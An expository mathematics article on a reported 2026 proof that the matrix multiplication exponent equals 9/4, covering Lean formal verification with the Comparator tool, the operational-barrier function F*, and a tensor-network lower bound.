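The kernel cannot check whether a formal definition of ω matches the usual one, so someone has to read the definition. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze's article on an earlier OpenAI release, warns that a mistake at this stage produces "a theorem that is true and off target".

An error in a definition could make an upper bound on ω trivial to prove. In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, the infimum of an empty set of real numbers is 0 by convention. Suppose ω is defined as the infimum of achievable exponents, but an error in the definition means that no program counts as correct. Then ω would be 0, and Lean would accept a proof of ω ≤ 9/4 that involves no matrix multiplication. The November theorem is less vulnerable to such errors because 0 is not equal to 9/4. Pass's formal theorem avoids infima by asserting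 that a suitable program exists for each n. It also uses Mathlib's definitions of matrices and their product, which leaves fewer definitions to check.

The definitions and statement of the November theorem are in a short challenge file, which Maier found readable. The proof is in a separate, much longer solution file. A reader who has checked the challenge file still needs to know that the solution proves the same statement, since it could redefine a term or symbol. A participant in an archived Lean Zulip discussion mentions changing the meaning of "not" as a known exploit.

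Comparator automates this comparison. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation page, describes the main steps:

1. Build both files in a sandbox, which prevents the solution from tampering with the challenge.
2. Compare every definition on which the theorem's statement depends.
3. Check that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. Run the complete proof through Lean's kernel again, and optionally through a second, separately written kernel called nanoda.

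The usual list of permitted axioms has three entries: one makes equivalent statements equal, one concerns quotients, and one is a form of the axiom of choice, which implies Zorn's lemma. The list omits the axiom behind "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so Comparator rejects a solution with gaps.

Comparator assumes that the challenge file is trustworthy, so people still need to read the definitions. Reservoir also warns about challenges that leave a definition open. For example, if a challenge left c to be defined and required a proof that ω = c, a solution could define c as ω and prove the equation in one line. The November challenge avoids this problem because its statement contains the number 9/4.

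OpenAI's collection shows why formalisation is useful. Maier reports that in October the company withdrew three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found. For the upper bound on ω, readers can also consult the expositions by Pass, Shpilka, Li and others, who worked through the argument and in several cases found new proofs. As of 30 November, Maier knew of no independent Comparator run for the November theorem and no public assessment of its lower bound by a specialist.

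## Why the exponent cannot go below 9/4

In October 2026, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved that no combination of interpolation, concavity, tripling and separation gives a bound below 9/4. Their result applies only to these steps, so an algorithm built from other identities could still have been faster. On 24 November, OpenAI ruled that out by proving that no algorithm has an exponent below 9/4.

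### A function that respects every step

Amanov and colleagues call their result an operational barrier. It concerns expressions that combine polynomial products, with their legs in any order, using direct sums, tensor products and partial direct sums. A derivation turns one expression into another using the four steps and standard rules, such as nesting two reductions.

To show that no derivation leads from ⟨r⟩ to ⟨n,n,n⟩ with r below n^(9/4), it is enough to find a function F* on expressions such that

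- no derivation ever increases F*,
- F*(⟨r⟩) = r,
- F*(⟨n,n,n⟩) = n^(9/4).

Any derivation from ⟨r⟩ to ⟨n,n,n⟩ then gives n^(9/4) ≤ r. In optimisation, a function like F* is called a dual certificate because it proves a limit on all solutions without examining each one. In the market analogy, F* is a price list under which no allowed exchange makes a profit.

For a polynomial product whose legs have sizes x, y and z, the smallest being m, the function is

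F* = ((3m − 1)/2)^(1/4) · ((x + y + z − m)/2)^(3/4).

F* adds over direct sums and multiplies over tensor products. For two expressions that share a leg, it follows the rule

F*(S ⊕₁ T) = (F*(S)^(4/3) + F*(T)^(4/3))^(3/4),

which is the superadditivity inequality with p = 3/4 and an equals sign.

The legs of P(1,n) have sizes 1, n and n, so its value is n^(3/4). The tensor ⟨n,n,n⟩ nests three such tensors, so its value is n^(9/4), or about 4.76 when n = 2. The legs of P(n,n) have sizes n, n and 2n − 1, which gives (3n − 1)/2.

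We can check the tripling degeneration on P(3,11), which yields two copies of P(3,3) and a middle product. The legs of P(3,3) have sizes 3, 3 and 5, and its value is 4. The middle product has the same three sizes in a different order, so its value is also 4. Together, the three products have the value

(3 · 4^(4/3))^(3/4) = 4 · 3^(3/4) ≈ 9.118.

The legs of P(3,11) have sizes 3, 11 and 13, so its value is

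4^(1/4) · 12^(3/4) = 4 · 3^(3/4),

exactly the same number. The other steps pass the test as well:

| Step | Example | Value of the result | Value of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | ⟨5⟩ yields P(3,3) | 4 | 5 |
| Concavity | Two copies of P(3,3) yield P(3,4) and P(3,2) | 6.722 | 6.727 |
| Tripling | P(3,11) yields three products of length 3 | 9.118 | 9.118 |
| Separation | (⟨1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1⟩) ⊗ P(2,2) yields ⟨2⟩ ⊗ P(1,2) | 3.364 | 4.204 |

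Closing the gaps in the first and last rows would not improve the exponent. Interpolation loses a factor of less than 4/3 on P(n,n), and separating n products using P(n,n) loses a factor of less than 3/2 when the products have equal values. These constant factors disappear for long polynomials and in high tensor powers.

Amanov and colleagues prove the inequalities for all lengths. Because F* multiplies over tensor products, the barrier also covers derivations that use high powers or catalysts. In early October, two GitHub repositories had already shown, using a similar function, that the growth argument for square matrices is optimal. The operational barrier is stronger because it covers every combination of the steps.

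### What a better identity would have needed

Adding a new identity to the four steps can bring the exponent below 9/4 only if the identity increases F*, meaning that its result has a larger F* than its source.

Many natural candidates fail this test. Suppose several products share a factor f of length a, and f is the shortest leg in each. Then m = a, and (x + y + z − m)/2 is half the number of right inputs and outputs, so F*^(4/3) is proportional to that number. No reduction can increase the number of independent right inputs or outputs. Products in which f is not the shortest leg have at most the same value per input and output, so producing them does not help. Tripling reaches the limit because P(3,11) has 11 right inputs and 13 outputs, as do the three short products together. The longer chain that packs five products into P(3,19) also reaches it, because P(3,19) has 40 right inputs and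 outputs in total, as do the five products together.

An identity that increases F* would have to start from something else. Strassen's tensor Str₃ = ⟨3,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,3,1⟩ provides an example. Its value is 6^(3/4), or about 3.83, and it takes four multiplications. If we nest it with its two rotated versions, the value is 6^(9/4), about 56.3, while computing the three versions separately takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. A scheme that computed the whole nest with 56 multiplications would have violated F*. By superadditivity it would also have given

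ω ≤ log 56 / log 6 ≈ 2.247.

Counting entries does not exclude such a scheme, because each leg of the nest has only 3 · 4 · 4 = 48 entries.

Early in November, Vrana and Zuiddam (2026), in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*, described another possible route below 9/4. It uses reductions from one direct sum of square matrix products to another. If the products in the source have sides ℓ_j and those in the result have sides h_i, then

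Σ h_i^σ ≤ Σ ℓ_j^σ

must hold for every σ between 2 and ω. Strassen had shown this in 1988 by proving that the values of spectral points at ⟨2,2,2⟩ fill the whole interval from 4 to 2^ω. A reduction for which the inequality fails at σ = 2.2 would therefore prove ω < 2.2, even if the inequality holds again at 9/4. On matrix products, F* tests only σ = 9/4, so it would not have detected such a failure.

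The barrier left the value of ω open. F* satisfies the inequalities that the four steps imply, but a spectral point must satisfy those implied by every reduction between tensors, including reductions that nobody has found. Amanov and colleagues did not know whether some spectral point agrees with F* on polynomial and matrix products. They noted that ω would be exactly 9/4 if one did.

### The lower bound of 24 November

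Besides showing that ω = 9/4 over every field, OpenAI's preprint *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths* gives a lower bound for each size. Maier reports that, for n ≥ 2, every arithmetic circuit for the product of two n-by-n matrices contains at least

n^(9/4)/2

multiplications and divisions, however many additions it uses.

Earlier lower bounds only improved the constant in front of n². Maier cites Markus Bläser's bound of 2.5n². The new bound is larger once n exceeds 625. For n = 10,000, it is 500 million multiplications or divisions, compared with 250 million for Bläser's.

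Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, writes in the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of any bound ω > 2 shocks him more than the value 9/4 itself. He had not expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of complexity theory. Proving an upper bound takes only one good family of algorithms, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet.

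Because ω is at least 9/4 and n^ω never exceeds the border rank of ⟨n,n,n⟩, that border rank is at least n^(9/4) for every n, with no unknown constant factor. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices therefore takes at least 512 products.

The factor 1/2 allows for circuits that mix the two matrices. If a₁ and a₂ are entries of A, and b₁ and b₂ are entries of B, then the single multiplication

(a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)

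contains both a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. One multiplication in a general circuit can thus do the work of at most two bilinear ones. The same holds for a division after we expand it as a power series.

The lower bound on border rank also limits how quickly an algorithm can check a matrix product without error. Chen (2026) proves in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* that if an algorithm always decides correctly whether AB = C for real matrices, using at most s arithmetic operations and comparisons, then the border rank of matrix multiplication is at most 30s. Such an algorithm therefore takes at least n^(9/4)/30 steps. Freivalds's randomised test takes only about n² steps, but it can make errors. It compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r of zeros and ones. Each trial detects a wrong product with probability at least 1/2, so a few repetitions make an error unlikely.

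### Testing whether words are distinct

The proof of the lower bound starts from the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different, where a word is a string of w bits.

The proof in the preprint uses tensor networks, which consist of small tensors joined by shared indices. To evaluate a network, we give every internal index a value, multiply the corresponding entries of all the tensors, and sum the products over all choices of values. In this proof, each tensor has at most three indices, and each index is a single bit.

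Such networks can simulate logic circuits. A tensor with ones in the cells (u, v, w) where w = u AND v acts as an AND gate, and a tensor with ones only at (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) copies a bit. For a given input, only one choice of internal bits is consistent with all the gates, so the sum has a single nonzero term. General networks can also contain other numbers, which allows terms to cancel.

One way to test whether words are distinct is to use a sorting network. Sorting puts equal words next to each other, so we only need to compare neighbours. For example, sorting 5, 3, 5, 1 gives 1, 3, 5, 5, and comparing the last two entries reveals the repetition. The best sorting networks for N words need on the order of N log N comparisons, and comparing two words takes a number of small tensors proportional to w. The total is on the order of log N tensors per input bit, which is at most a constant times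 w if w is proportional to log N.

The preprint proves that this work cannot fall below a fixed positive power of w. The bound holds even for a network that tests many lists at once and shares work among them. This matters because fast matrix multiplication also saves work by sharing it among many computations.

OpenAI then argues by contradiction, assuming that some algorithm beats the exponent 9/4 by a fixed margin. The preprint shows that one could use this algorithm to compress a network that tests for distinct words, and then compress the result again. Repeating this often enough would reduce the network's size per input bit below the proven minimum, so no such algorithm exists.

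*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026, last updated on 5 December) describes an independent check of the distinctness bound. The group rebuilt the formal proof's 592 Lean modules using only the standard library, and two separate proof checkers accepted the result. The group also proved in Lean that every logic circuit whose gates have two inputs translates into a network of this kind, so the bound applies to these circuits too. The power of w in the bound is positive, but nobody has worked out its explicit value.

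For a list of total length n, the bound grows like n times a power of log n. Earlier lower bounds for logic circuits on problems of this kind were only linear in n, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. Faisal reports that two outside mathematicians, not OpenAI, noticed the significance of this intermediate result.

### The triangle and the tripod

The link between the word problem and the number 9/4 is geometric. The entries of the three matrices have the index pairs (i,j), (j,k) and (i,k), so if we draw i, j and k as the corners of a triangle, each matrix corresponds to a side.

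Maier explains that the preprint assigns each tensor a "price", which behaves like a distance between the locations of its shared indices. The critical arrangement for matrix multiplication is a tripod, in which three arms of equal length run from a centre to the corners, so every path from one corner to another runs along two arms and through the centre. According to Maier, this arrangement gives exactly the ratio 9/4.

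Most of the preprint's 111 pages are about turning this picture into a working compression method. The construction uses "sphere tensors" and performs sorting and table lookup inside tensor networks.

### A spectral point at 9/4

The theorem also answers part of the question about F*. Since ω is the largest value of τ at any spectral point, ω = 9/4 means that some spectral point φ has

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 9/4.

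The quadratic inequality from the analysis of rectangular matrices then determines all three exponents. For the weights (1 + s, 1, 1) with s > 0, it becomes

4p₁ + 4(1 + s)(p₂ + p₃) ≤ (3 + s)².

Because the exponents add up to 9/4, the terms without s cancel. Dividing what remains by s leaves

4(p₂ + p₃) ≤ 6 + s.

This holds for every positive s, so p₂ + p₃ is at most 3/2. The same is true of p₁ + p₂ and p₁ + p₃. The three sums add up to 2 · 9/4 = 9/2, so each must equal 3/2, and therefore p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 3/4.

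Hence φ(⟨n,m,p⟩) = (nmp)^(3/4) = F*(⟨n,m,p⟩), so F* agrees with a true spectral point on matrix products. In October, nobody knew whether a spectral point with three equal exponents attains the maximum. We now know that only such points attain it.

The duality theorem guarantees that the spectral point φ exists but gives no formula for it, and φ is not among the spectral points that mathematicians have constructed. Vrana and Zuiddam note that if those were all the spectral points of tensors with three legs, ω would be 2.

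On polynomial products, φ may still differ from F*. For P(2,2), the growth argument and interpolation show only that the geometric mean of φ over the six leg orders lies between (10/3)^(3/4) ≈ 2.47 and 3, while F* is 2.5. For large n, the corresponding range for P(n,n) is about 1.48n to 2n, and F* is about 1.5n. Knowing ω does not narrow either range to a single value.
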